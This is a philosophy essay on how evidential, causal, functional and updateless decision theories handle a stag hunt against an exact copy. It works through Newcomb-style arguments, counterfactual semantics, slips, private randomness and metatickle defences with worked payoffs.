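In the prisoner's dilemma, evidential theory recommends silence, which leaves the prisoner worse off than confessing would, whatever her copy does. Silence can look good only as evidence that the copy is silent too. In the stag hunt, whether hunting stag makes the hunter better or worse off depends on what her copy does. If she hunts stag, the copy does too, and she gets 1 more than she would have by hunting hare. It is therefore unfair to accuse her of giving something up to get good evidence. A causal theorist can still object to her reason for choosing stag, since she could not cause the copy to hunt it.

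In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) denies that a player's connection with her copy is merely evidential. He imagines walking up to what looks like a giant mirror and touching flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and his double stands on the other side. If he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie grants that he does not cause the second throw, but says he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and thinks it is just as good as causation for getting things done.

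Leslie uses this idea to attack the dominance argument for confessing. Suppose an actor is watching you and will almost certainly copy whatever you do. Confessing would be a mistake because your choice influences the actor's, even though a table of the four possible outcomes seems to show that you do better by confessing whatever the actor does. Leslie concludes that the dominance argument fails here because it treats connected choices as if they were disconnected, and that it fails with a replica for the same reason.

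Causal theorists already accept the point about the actor, since they apply dominance only when the agent's act has no influence on the states. They can still reject Leslie's claim that the double would throw a stone if he did. Lewis accepts only a reading of such counterfactuals that holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. To suppose that the double would have acted differently, we have to backtrack to an earlier difference that would have changed them both. On Leslie's account, the copy also ensures the hunter's act just as much as she ensures the copy's, and it is unclear why that should give her the kind of control that matters to choice. Still, Leslie needs to prove less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, because hare does not dominate stag.

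Functional decision theory gives another reason for the same choice. According to Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent who follows it treats her choice and her twin's as results of the same decision procedure, and asks what would happen if that procedure had a different result. In the worked game she would compare 4 with 3, as an evidential hunter does, but without treating her choice as evidence of her twin's.

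### The argument from success

If both hunters follow EDT, they get 4 each. If both follow CDT, they get 4 each when p is above 3/4 and 3 each when it is below. An evidential theorist can therefore ask causal hunters "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", the question that Lewis's title quotes.

Weatherson sets out a version of this argument due to Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both, and everyone can see this in advance. CDT therefore commits its followers to a choice that foreseeably does worse. In the stag hunt, the argument applies only to causal theorists who sometimes recommend or permit hare. Followers of Weirich's rule always hunt stag, so they do as well as evidential hunters.

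Lewis replies that causal agents in Newcomb's problem never had a chance to get the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The first part of this reply also applies to a hare hunter, who had no way to get the payoff of 4 once her copy was hunting hare.

Whether she can use the second part depends on her version of CDT. If she thinks either act is permissible, she can't call the hunters who got 4 irrational. If she thinks the right choice depends on an agent's initial credences, as Joyce does, she has to admit that hunters who started with a higher p were rational to hunt stag. She can say that she was right to hunt hare given her own credences, but then her lower payoff results from her forecast about herself. Only a theorist who considers stag irrational for everyone can use all of Lewis's reply.

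Some causal theories do have that consequence. Gallow's theory favours hare whatever the value of p, because a hare hunter does better by 3 than she would have done by switching, while a stag hunter does better by only 1. Weatherson groups it with theories by Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* defends this approach through a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe concludes that we should judge a choice by the wealth it creates, not by how much the chooser ends up with. She compares people who take one box to an heir who invests a large fortune badly. By this standard, the hare hunter can say that she chose better and that the stag hunter merely faced better options.

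Chloe accepts that her rule can make her poorer. In one game, envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time predicted that she would choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Choosing X brings in $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have brought in. Choosing Y brings in $20, which is $70 less than X would have brought in on average. Chloe takes X because it wastes less. But in the stag hunt, neither hunter wastes anything. The hare hunter creates more wealth only because her alternative was to hunt a stag alone and get nothing. It seems odd to call the stag hunter irrational when she got more and could not have done better by switching.

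Causal theorists can also question whether comparing earnings is fair. Gallow's Chloe describes Fred, who sees $1,000,000 in one transparent box and still leaves the $1,000 in the other. He ends up richer than Erica, who found no million in her box, but Erica agrees that he chose badly. She says they faced different choices, because people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

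On that standard, an evidential hunter who is sure of stag faces a different choice from a causal hunter with a p of 0.5, so the evidential hunter's extra unit does not show that evidential theory is better. Erica could require only that both hunters have the same probabilities conditional on each act. They meet that requirement, since both are certain that their copies will match them, but a causal theorist who relies on p has no reason to accept it as sufficient. Weatherson describes a similar exchange about a two-stage case from Ian Wells in which evidential agents predictably do worse. Ahmed objected that the agents had different evidence about their own later choices. Weatherson answers that evidential and causal agents also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, so if such differences make comparisons unfair, the argument from success fails in Newcomb's problem too.

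Lewis thought that the argument ended in a standoff. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational under EDT. The announcement gives that choice the highest evidential value, which makes it rational under EDT and contradicts the supposition that it is irrational. An evidential agent therefore can't foresee, when she chooses, that the irrational choice will be more profitable. She can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality, but only because she already measures an act by what she expects given that she performs it. A causal theorist who rejects that measure has no independent reason to be impressed by the comparison of 4 with 3 in the stag hunt. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the argument from success does not resolve the debate over CDT.

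In Weatherson's game with a coin and a demon, evidential agents predictably do worse than followers of Gallow's theory, so evidential theorists have a reason of their own to be wary of the argument from success. Ahmed's objection to Wells does not apply to this game, because the two kinds of agent choose differently only when the coin lands tails, and in that case they have the same beliefs.

The result also depends on a payoff that has no bearing on that choice. Followers of Gallow's theory get 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails. If we replace the 400 with any positive amount y, neither theory's recommendations change, and evidential agents still average 42. But followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + y)/4, which is below 42 whenever y is less than 60. Weatherson infers that average returns show which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start,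 whereas both theories are meant to guide what she does now.

A hunter who could train herself to hunt stag before she was copied would have a causal reason to do so, since the training would also shape her copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can likewise approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box, while maintaining that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The trained stag hunter faces no such conflict, because p is then close to 1 and hunting stag is rational under CDT. If the copy already exists, her training can't influence it, and a causal theorist needs some other reason to prefer stag.

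## Whether outcomes in which the copies differ should count

The causal value of hunting stag is 4p + 0 × (1 − p). The second term covers the case in which the hunter goes after the stag alone, which she is certain will not happen if her exact copy is deterministic. The term adds nothing to the sum, but it still matters because any probability assigned to that case, 1 − p, reduces the weight on the payoff of 4.

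The 1 − p is her credence that the copy hunts hare, not her credence that she will hunt stag alone. The dispute is about whether the payoff of 0 should affect her choice when she knows she will never get it.

### Schwarz's duplicates and the small miracle

Schwarz raised the question in 2008 with a different game. Row and Column each choose option 1 or option 2, and their payoffs are always equal.

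| | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row chooses 2** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the players are perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe, and know it, they must get either 0 each by choosing option 1 or 1 each by choosing option 2. Option 2 then seems better. Schwarz would like CDT to recommend it, but can't see how it could. Let q be Row's credence that Column chooses option 1. Option 1 has a causal value of 2(1 − q) and option 2 has one of 1 + q, so option 1 looks better the more confident Row is that both will choose option 2, and CDT recommends it whenever q is below 1/3.

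A reader of Schwarz's post considered having each player toss a coin, which would give them an average payoff of 1.25 if the coins were independent. But the reader saw that this would not help, because the duplicates' coins must land the same way, so the players would still get 0 or 1.

The causal verdict depends on how we work out what would have happened if Row had chosen differently. On Lewis's account, which is the standard one, we look at the possible world most similar to ours in which Row makes the other choice. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together fix what Row does, so a world where Row does something else must have a different past or different laws. As Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Lewis holds that the most similar world matches ours until about the time of the choice, when a small violation of our laws, or "miracle",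 makes Row choose differently. After that, our laws hold again.

Suppose both players choose option 2. In the most similar world where Row chooses option 1, a small miracle happens in Row's brain. We have no reason to add another in Column's brain, so Column still chooses option 2 and each player gets 2. So Row would have done better by choosing option 1. But as Schwarz points out, if Row actually chooses option 1, no miracle happens, Column chooses it too, and they get nothing.

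The same reasoning explains why the worked game includes a payoff of 0. If both hunters are about to hunt hare, then in the most similar world where the agent hunts stag, a miracle occurs in her brain but not in the copy's, so she hunts stag alone and gets 0.

### Consulting only the worlds she thinks possible

Schwarz asks whether the agent should consider only "doxastically possible" worlds, meaning worlds consistent with everything she is certain of. He also asks whether it is legitimate to justify a choice by a result it would probably have, when she is certain that the result will never occur.

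In the worked game, this restriction would settle the matter. Every world the hunter thinks possible is one where the copies match, so the closest such world where she hunts stag gives her 4, and the closest where she hunts hare gives her 3. She should hunt stag at any p above 0. (At p = 0, she thinks no world possible in which she hunts stag.)

The restriction would also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem if the agent is certain that the predictor is right. She then thinks only two outcomes are possible, taking one box and getting £1,000,000 or taking both and getting £1,000, so she should take one. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she also thinks the prediction could be wrong. She can then compare her options with the contents of the box held fixed, and CDT again recommends taking both.

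A tiny doubt about the copying can therefore reverse the verdict. Suppose a hunter whose p is 0.5 learns of a one-in-a-billion chance that the copying failed. Worlds where the hunters differ are now possible for her, and if the copy is going to hunt hare, the closest world where she hunts stag is one of these. The value of stag therefore falls from 4 to about 2. It is hard to believe that such a small chance of error should matter so much. Under EDT, the same doubt lowers the value of stag by only a few billionths.

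The restriction also treats Schwarz's game and Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor alike, although Schwarz feels more strongly that duplicates should choose option 2 than that one should take one box. He wonders whether this is because his game has no stable solution. If so, the stag hunt would belong with Newcomb's problem rather than with his game, since both stag and hare are stable.

Schwarz later found that Reed Richter had published a similar puzzle in the 1980s. Two people in separate rooms each have a button. If both push, they get €10 each. If neither does, they lose €1,000 each, and if only one does, they get €100 each. Pushing seems obviously right for duplicates, but under CDT an agent should not push if she is more than about 92 per cent sure that her duplicate will push.

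Schwarz tentatively defends CDT by criticising the agent's beliefs. Someone who decides not to push must be very confident that the other person will push, which is crazy if the other person is a duplicate who will do whatever she does. Richter replied in the comments that a pair who had played 1,000 times and always pushed could reasonably be confident of pushing again. With that confidence, they would have to give up CDT to keep pushing. Schwarz agreed that a causal reasoner in this game can't be both confident and fully reflective about what she will do.

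A pair that had hunted stag together 1,000 times would have no such conflict, because each would be confident that the other would hunt stag, which would make stag the better act under CDT. But a pair that had hunted hare together 1,000 times would be equally justified in expecting hare, and they would hunt hare again because each would expect to be alone in hunting stag. Schwarz's defence gives no grounds for faulting their beliefs, so a critic has to challenge counting the payoff of 0 for hunting stag alone.

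### Why causal theorists count them

Causal theorists reply that we can't compare two acts without considering what would happen if we performed the one we are going to reject. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of CDT accepted versions of it that rely on such counterfactuals. He quotes Joyce's view that evaluating an act means asking "what would happen were it to be done".

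A driver on a mountain road may be certain that she won't steer over the edge, because she knows that she would die if she did. If she ignored her death because it won't happen, she would lose her reason for staying on the road. Similarly, a hunter who is certain that she will hunt hare can still ask what she would get from hunting stag. CDT gives an answer even at p = 0, where the ordinary evidential formula gives none.

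The driver's case does not fully justify the 0, though. She is certain that she won't steer over the edge, but she thinks she will die if she does. The hunter, by contrast, is certain that even if she hunts stag, she won't do so alone. Causal theorists therefore need to explain why a combination should still count when she can rule it out whichever choice she makes.

They can do so by distinguishing what an act indicates from what it would change. Suppose two well-made clocks strike noon together every day. If you held back the hammer of one, the other would still strike, even if you were certain that they would always strike together. Harper's defence of using the 0 relies on the same distinction.

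*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how an experimenter could in principle measure the causal value of an act. The experimenter would find agents similar to the one choosing, assign them acts at random, and record their payoffs. The assignments must come from outside the situation, so that a predictor could not have foreseen them. For the stag hunt, the experimenter could take many pairs of copies and force one member of each pair to hunt stag. If 30 per cent of the other members hunted stag, the forced hunters would average a payoff of 1.2, which is the 4p that CDT assigns to stag at p = 0.3.

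The 0 therefore describes something people could observe, but only in pairs where someone has interfered with one of the copies. An opponent will say that the hunter's own decision involves no such interference, because it arises in the normal way from the procedure the copies share, and so leaves them matched.

### Outcomes that would break the laws of nature

Other philosophers have tried to keep CDT while excluding some impossible outcomes. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals makes it easy to construct cases in which CDT goes wrong if the laws are deterministic.

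In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe Simone, who can bet on a claim about the past that she considers 99 per cent likely. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. Ordinary causal reasoning gives the bet an expected value of about $9,900, although she knows that betting can only lose her $10.

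Sandgren and Williamson think Simone should refuse. Even if she would win the car if she bet, they consider this irrelevant because winning would require different laws. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory first removes any combination of act and state that the agent knows would break the laws. For each act, it then spreads her credence over the remaining states and calculates causal expected utility as usual.

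The same procedure selects stag in the worked game. The hunters started in the same state and follow the same deterministic laws, so one can't hunt stag while the other hunts hare unless a law fails. Once we remove the outcomes in which they differ, all the weight for stag goes to the case in which the copy also hunts stag, and all the weight for hare goes to the case in which it also hunts hare. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, as long as the hunter has some credence that the copy will hunt stag and some that it will hunt hare.

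By the same reasoning, though, a prisoner with a deterministic exact copy should stay silent, since either both prisoners get one year or both get five. This contradicts a verdict that many causal theorists regard as central. Sandgren and Williamson still recommend taking both boxes from an ordinary, fallible predictor, because the agent doesn't know which outcomes would break the laws. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can recommend it in every version of Newcomb's problem.

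Kment proposes a less abrupt rule, under which the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. This amounts to following EDT if she thinks those facts determine her act, and CDT if she thinks they don't. When she is unsure, she averages the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks the corresponding possibility is.

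For example, suppose a hunter is 60 per cent sure that facts she can't affect determine her choice, and that she would otherwise give the copy even odds of hunting stag. Hunting stag is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, so she should hunt stag. If she is only 40 per cent sure, it is worth 2.8 and she should hunt hare. A small doubt about determinism therefore changes the value of hunting stag only slightly. This approach requires giving up the general dominance principle that causal theorists use to defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, and Kment argues for a restricted version instead.

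In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) attribute CDT's trouble with deterministic laws to the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, not to CDT itself. One alternative, which Kment discusses, is to keep the laws fixed and suppose that the past was slightly different. This removes the miracle, but it does not by itself lead the hunter to choose stag. If the difference is confined to her own past, the copy still hunts hare. For the copy to hunt stag too, the difference must be in something that shaped both hunters, which requires the kind of backtracking that Weirich uses.

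### Carlsmith's software twins

In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith rejects the causal approach more directly. He imagines a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. The two systems can be so far apart that even light from one could not reach the other before it chooses.

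Carlsmith thinks that taking the $1,000 is crazy. He imagines that you and your twin each have a whiteboard. To make some words appear on your twin's board, you need only write them on your own. You can't make the boards differ, even for ten million dollars. In his view, you control what your twin does in the sense that matters for choice, although you don't cause it.

He also objects to the numbers CDT uses. If you are 99 per cent sure that your twin will take the $1,000, sending the million has a causal expected value of $10,000. But you know you will get $1,000,000 if you send it, so $10,000 is not what you should expect. Causal theorists can accept this and reply that they never meant the $10,000 as a forecast of what you will get if you send the million.

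The central question is what kind of freedom a deterministic agent has. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that we can act freely even if the past and the laws of nature determine what we do. What your program would do was already settled when someone copied it, but the choice is still up to you. He concludes that you also have a kind of control over what was already settled. He means that you can decide what will turn out to have been true all along, not that you can change the past.

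This argument doesn't depend on certainty, unlike the restriction to worlds the agent thinks possible. Carlsmith thinks that a strong correlation should still count if the copying is slightly faulty or if one twin gets a red hat and the other a blue one. But he has to give up the common-sense idea that we control only what we can affect. On his view, each twin controls the other, and an agent can even control events that happened long before the choice. He accepts that this is weird and remains unsure which theory should replace CDT.

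### Spohn's common cause

Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that causal theorists can take one box without accepting any new form of control. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but now thinks the usual analysis confuses an action with the decision that causes it.

Spohn illustrates the difference with the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. Drinking it would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and whether you later drink doesn't affect the payment. If you think only about the act of drinking, you have no reason to do it. But if you can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Spohn thinks you should decide to drink, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, and then carry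 out the decision.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and her taking one box, a causal theorist can count the million among the effects of the decision. But she seems to decide only when she is standing in front of the boxes, long after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

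The argument is harder to apply to an exact copy. Each hunter's decision causes her own act but not the copy's. If something earlier causes both decisions, such as the program installed in each hunter, then that is the common cause. Spohn agrees that taking both boxes is rational when the common cause produces the decision in this way. The corresponding causal value of stag is 4p.

His argument would support stag if the hunter made her decision before someone copied her. A commitment to hunt stag that both hunters inherited would be a cause of both acts, and she could value it at 4. This does not help hunters who match by coincidence, nor a hunter who deliberates and discovers that she was committed to hare all along. (Spohn treats games between two reasoners separately, using what he calls dependency equilibria.)

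### Choosing the policy instead of the act

MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar distinction using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their graphs include both the agent's act and her policy, the rule that produces the act. To calculate the value of an act under CDT, we set the act directly and cut the arrow to it from the policy. We could instead set the policy and let the act follow.

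For the hunters, the result depends on what it means to change a policy. Suppose both run the same source code, compiled separately for each. If one hunter supposes that only her own compiled version is different, the copy's version stays the same, but if she supposes that the source code compiles differently wherever it runs, both versions change.

| What the hunter supposes is different | What the copy does | Value of stag |
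|---|---|---|
| Her act | What it was going to do anyway | 4p |
| Her own compiled policy | What it was going to do anyway | 4p |
| How the shared code compiles everywhere | The same as she does | 4 |

Choosing a policy is therefore not enough to make the hunter choose stag. MacDermott and colleagues show that in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, an agent who chooses her policy but reasons about ordinary physical causes still defects. She cooperates only if she treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own. They define functional decision theory as the combination of choosing a policy and treating its logical consequences like effects.

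MacDermott and colleagues also identify a drawback of this approach. We know, at least in principle, how to run an experiment that assigns acts or physical policies at random, but not one that changes what a piece of code does everywhere. We therefore can't yet say how an agent could learn the effects of such a change. They suggest that an agent could avoid the problem by treating her policy as evidence instead, which would probably lead to the same choices in most cases.

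The approach can also rely on an impossible outcome. If the shared code in fact outputs hare, the two hunters can't both hunt stag, just as they can't do different things. So the hunter can't reject the payoff of 0 simply because hunting stag alone is impossible, since the payoff of 4 may describe something impossible too. The two cases differ because she can rule out hunting stag alone before she decides, but can't yet rule out either outcome in which the copies match.

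### Why an updateless agent can hunt stag with itself

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also has the agent choose the output of a shared procedure. She evaluates that output using the beliefs she had before making any observations. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes two early versions. In UDT 1.0, an agent who has made an observation uses those earlier beliefs to judge how good it would be for her code to respond to that observation with a given act. In UDT 1.1, she first finds the best complete policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, and then takes the act it assigns to her actual observation. The essay notes that this change ensures the agent "can hunt stag with itself".

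The change matters when the copies see different things. Suppose one hunter wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room, and before waking each thought she was equally likely to be in either. If the code outputs stag in both rooms, she expects 4. If it outputs hare in both, she expects 3. If it outputs stag in only one, the hunter in that room gets 0 and the other gets 3, so she expects 1.5.

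Under UDT 1.0, the hunter in the red room decides only what the code does in red rooms, so she needs to estimate how likely it is to output stag in blue ones. If she is 30 per cent confident that it does, stag is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25 and hare is worth 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.55. She hunts hare, and her copy may do the same for the same reason. She would hunt stag only if her confidence were at least 3/8. Under UDT 1.1, she compares policies that cover both rooms and chooses the one that outputs stag in both, whatever she would have guessed about the other room.

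An exact copy, however, gets the same input as the agent, so both hunters do whatever the code outputs for that input. An agent using UDT 1.0 therefore already compares 4 for both hunting stag with 3 for both hunting hare, and hunts stag. Choosing a complete policy adds nothing when there is only one observation to respond to. MacDermott and colleagues note more generally that setting aside one's observations makes no difference in a game where each twin makes a single choice without observing anything.

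Updateless decision theory (UDT) requires a larger sacrifice in some other problems. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the other only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 if she sees the million. An updateless agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000, although she could take both, because agents with her policy usually find the million there.

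UDT also doesn't give her a general way to coordinate with others. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that one agent can sensibly choose a policy for all her copies because they share starting beliefs. Two updateless agents with different code may not share starting beliefs, and each must choose a policy without first learning what the other is like. A hunter facing such a partner can't make both of them hunt stag by choosing her own code's output, because her partner's act depends on different code.

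## What evidential reasoning must assume to reach stag

If r is the probability that the copy hunts stag given that the agent does, then V(stag) = 4r and V(hare) = 3, so EDT recommends stag only if r is above 3/4. For a deterministic exact copy, r is well above that.

But r can fall below 3/4 even when both hunters run the same procedure on the same inputs, because they may sometimes fail to do what the procedure selects, or each may have her own source of randomness. Some philosophers would add that r falls if the agent knows herself so well that her act gives her no further evidence about the copy.

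### Slips between the procedure and the act

Suppose the hunters share a deterministic procedure but don't always carry out its output. A hunter whose procedure selects hare might, for example, misread the tracks and follow the stag. Let d be the agent's credence that the procedure selects stag. Let e be the chance that a hunter departs from the output, with each hunter's slips independent of the other's. The agent can end up hunting stag because the procedure selects stag and she follows it, or because it selects hare and she slips. So

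r = [d(1 − e)² + (1 − d)e²] / [d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e].

The numerator is the probability that both hunt stag, and the denominator is the probability that the agent hunts stag. The table gives V(stag) for some illustrative values.

| Chance of a slip (e) | V(stag) at d = 0.5 | V(stag) at d = 0.05 | V(stag) at d = 0.001 | Value of d at which stag and hare tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none |
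| 0.001 | 3.99 | 3.92 | 2.00 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 0.39 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 3.28 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.325 |

If the chance of a slip is 1 per cent, a hunter who thinks the procedure is equally likely to select stag or hare still values stag at 3.92. A hunter who is 99.9 per cent sure that it selects hare values stag at only 0.39, because given that she hunts stag, there is a 91 per cent chance that she has slipped, and in that case the copy is almost certainly hunting hare.

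The break-even value of d is e(3 − 4e)/(1 − 2e), which is roughly 3e when slips are rare. So she should hunt stag only if she thinks the procedure is at least three times as likely to select stag as a hunter is to slip. If e is above 1/4, EDT never recommends stag, because even a hunter who is certain that the procedure selects it has an r of only 1 − e, which is below the 3/4 needed.

An evidential hunter can therefore ignore the forecast of her own choice only if the copying is perfect. Even when it isn't, she depends on the forecast much less than a causal hunter does. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, CDT recommends stag only if d is above about 0.755, compared with 0.03 for EDT.

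She would also need an unusual reason to be so sure of hare. If she starts with even odds and knows that she follows EDT, her first calculation favours stag, which should raise d. But suppose the procedure has selected hare on all of 1,000 earlier hunts. Laplace's rule, which Skyrms uses in his model of inductive deliberation, then gives d = 1/1002, or about 0.001. At a slip rate of 1 per cent, she hunts hare again, adding another hare to the record. Without that record, she would have chosen stag.

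One solution is to evaluate the procedure's output instead of the act. If the procedure selects stag, her expected payoff is 4(1 − e)² + 3e. If it selects hare, her expected payoff is 3(1 − e) + 4e². With e = 0.01, these are about 3.95 and 2.97, and neither depends on d. The difference is always 1 − 2e, so selecting stag is better whenever the hunters are more likely to follow the procedure than to depart from it. Slips therefore undermine the argument for stag only if her options are performances, which can happen by accident, rather than decisions.

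The calculation also assumes that the hunters slip independently. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, discusses van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. Sobel finds this implausible, since a prisoner has no reason to think that he will have a stroke if and only if his partner does. The objection is fair for ordinary prisoners, but exact copies in duplicate surroundings would have strokes at the same time. For a hunter who is nearly certain that the procedure selects hare, r is roughly the probability that the copy slips given that she does. If that probability is 0.8, she values stag at about 3.2 and should hunt it.

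If slips are impossible and d is 0, the formula for r becomes 0/0, so r is undefined and EDT can't assign stag a value. Taking a limit doesn't settle r, because the result depends on whether d or e is held at 0. With e at 0, r stays at 1 as d shrinks towards 0, but with d at 0, r equals e and shrinks with it. She could avoid the problem by resolving to hunt stag if she ever became certain that she would hunt hare. If she knew she would keep this resolution, she could never reasonably become certain that she would hunt hare.

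### Private randomness

A shared procedure can also be random by design. Suppose each hunter has the same chance x of hunting stag, and the random events inside one are independent of those inside the other. If the agent knows x, she learns nothing more about the copy from her own act, so r = x. If x is known to be 1/2, V(stag) is only 2, even though the two procedures are identical.

If she doesn't know x, her act gives her some evidence about it. Suppose she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that she hunts stag is then the average of x, which is 1/2, and the probability that both hunt stag is the average of x², which is 1/3. So r is 2/3, V(stag) is about 2.67, and EDT recommends hare.

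More generally, if her distribution for x has mean m and variance v, then

r = m + v/m.

The term v/m comes entirely from her uncertainty about the procedure. If x is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, r is 0.82 and she should hunt stag. If x is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, r is only 0.52 and she should hunt hare, although her overall probability of hunting stag is 1/2 in both cases. A deterministic copy is the extreme case, in which x must be 0 or 1, so r is 1. A procedure that leans strongly one way therefore supports stag when she does not yet know which way it leans.

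This treats her act as a random outcome whose probability she can't adjust. If she can choose her probability of hunting stag, the copy will choose the same one, and she should hunt stag with certainty, as in Sasidevan and Sinha's co-action argument.

The assumption that x could be anything from 0 to 1 is also odd for someone who knows she follows EDT. If EDT recommends hare and she always does what it recommends, her chance of hunting stag is 0. Her choice can be random only if some part of her that EDT doesn't govern influences it.

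### The tickle and metatickle defences

If she knows x exactly, her act is no longer evidence about the copy. Some evidential theorists have argued that self-knowledge has this effect in general, in order to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. If they are right, the evidential argument for stag may fail.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains the idea with a literal tickle. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once you know whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the million. You then expect £1,000 more from taking both boxes, so EDT recommends this.

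Such a tickle is rarely available, but Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. In Khan's example, a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking seems to be bad news because smokers are more likely to have the gene. But on Eells's view, the gene can make a rational agent smoke only by affecting what she believes and wants. If she already knows how much she wants a cigarette, she learns nothing more about the gene by smoking one.

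Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting.

To apply this to the stag hunt, let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the defence works, then once she knows T,

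P(copy hunts stag | she hunts stag and T) = P(copy hunts stag | T).

The left side is r and the right side is p, so V(stag) becomes 4p. The evidential hunter, who had a reason to hunt stag whatever the value of p, now has the same 3/4 threshold as a causal hunter. An evidential theorist who uses metatickles to justify taking both boxes therefore can't assume without argument that r is 1 in the stag hunt. She has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation with a predictor but not the correlation with a copy.

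Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also guide people who know themselves less well. In the stag hunt, this would have the strange consequence that a hunter with little self-knowledge would keep her high r and hunt stag, while a more self-aware hunter might lose it and hunt hare. Huttegger replies that every normative theory is demanding, and that we should compare the best version of each theory to decide which is the better guide. On that approach, the self-aware hunter is the relevant case.

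### Models of how the correlation fades

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent acquires this self-knowledge. Skyrms modelled the process and concluded that it does not reconcile the two theories. In his model, an evidential agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. The correlation between her act and the state fades as she approaches certainty about what she will do.

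In Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent still sees a strong correlation, so she moves towards taking one box. As she nears certainty, the correlation weakens until the two acts are equally valuable, and she stops deliberating. Skyrms describes her as almost sure of one box but still troubled by "nagging Eellsian doubts". CDT, by contrast, forbids taking one box. An agent who starts out sure enough of taking both boxes does become certain of it, so in this model the outcome depends on where she starts.

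The same assumptions have a different effect in the stag hunt. Let x now be the agent's credence that she will hunt stag. Let D be the difference between the copy's probability of hunting stag if she does and its probability of hunting stag if she hunts hare. Because the hunters are copies, p should equal x, which implies

r = x + (1 − x)D.

Suppose, for example, that D = 4x(1 − x), so that D is 1 at even odds and falls to 0 as she approaches certainty of either act. Stag is then better whenever x is above about 0.22. A hunter who starts at even odds becomes certain of stag, and one who starts at 0.20 becomes certain of hare. Neither stops short of certainty, because each act is still the better one for a hunter who is nearly certain that both copies will perform it.

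Skyrms's agent in Newcomb's problem stops deliberating when the acts have equal value. Huttegger thinks this is too early, because her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and she could learn more by examining her own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, the correlation keeps fading as she deliberates, however confident she is of either act. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she eventually regards her choice as irrelevant to the contents and turns to taking both. Eells had instead answered Skyrms by supposing that an agent under pressure to decide will avoid staying undecided. Huttegger objects that a feeling of urgency is not among the preferences that EDT evaluates, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory.

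Khan shows that Huttegger's success depends on the structure of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, taking one box can be as good as taking both only if the million is more likely, by some fixed amount, given one box than given two. Once the two probabilities are equal, for whatever reason, taking both must be better.

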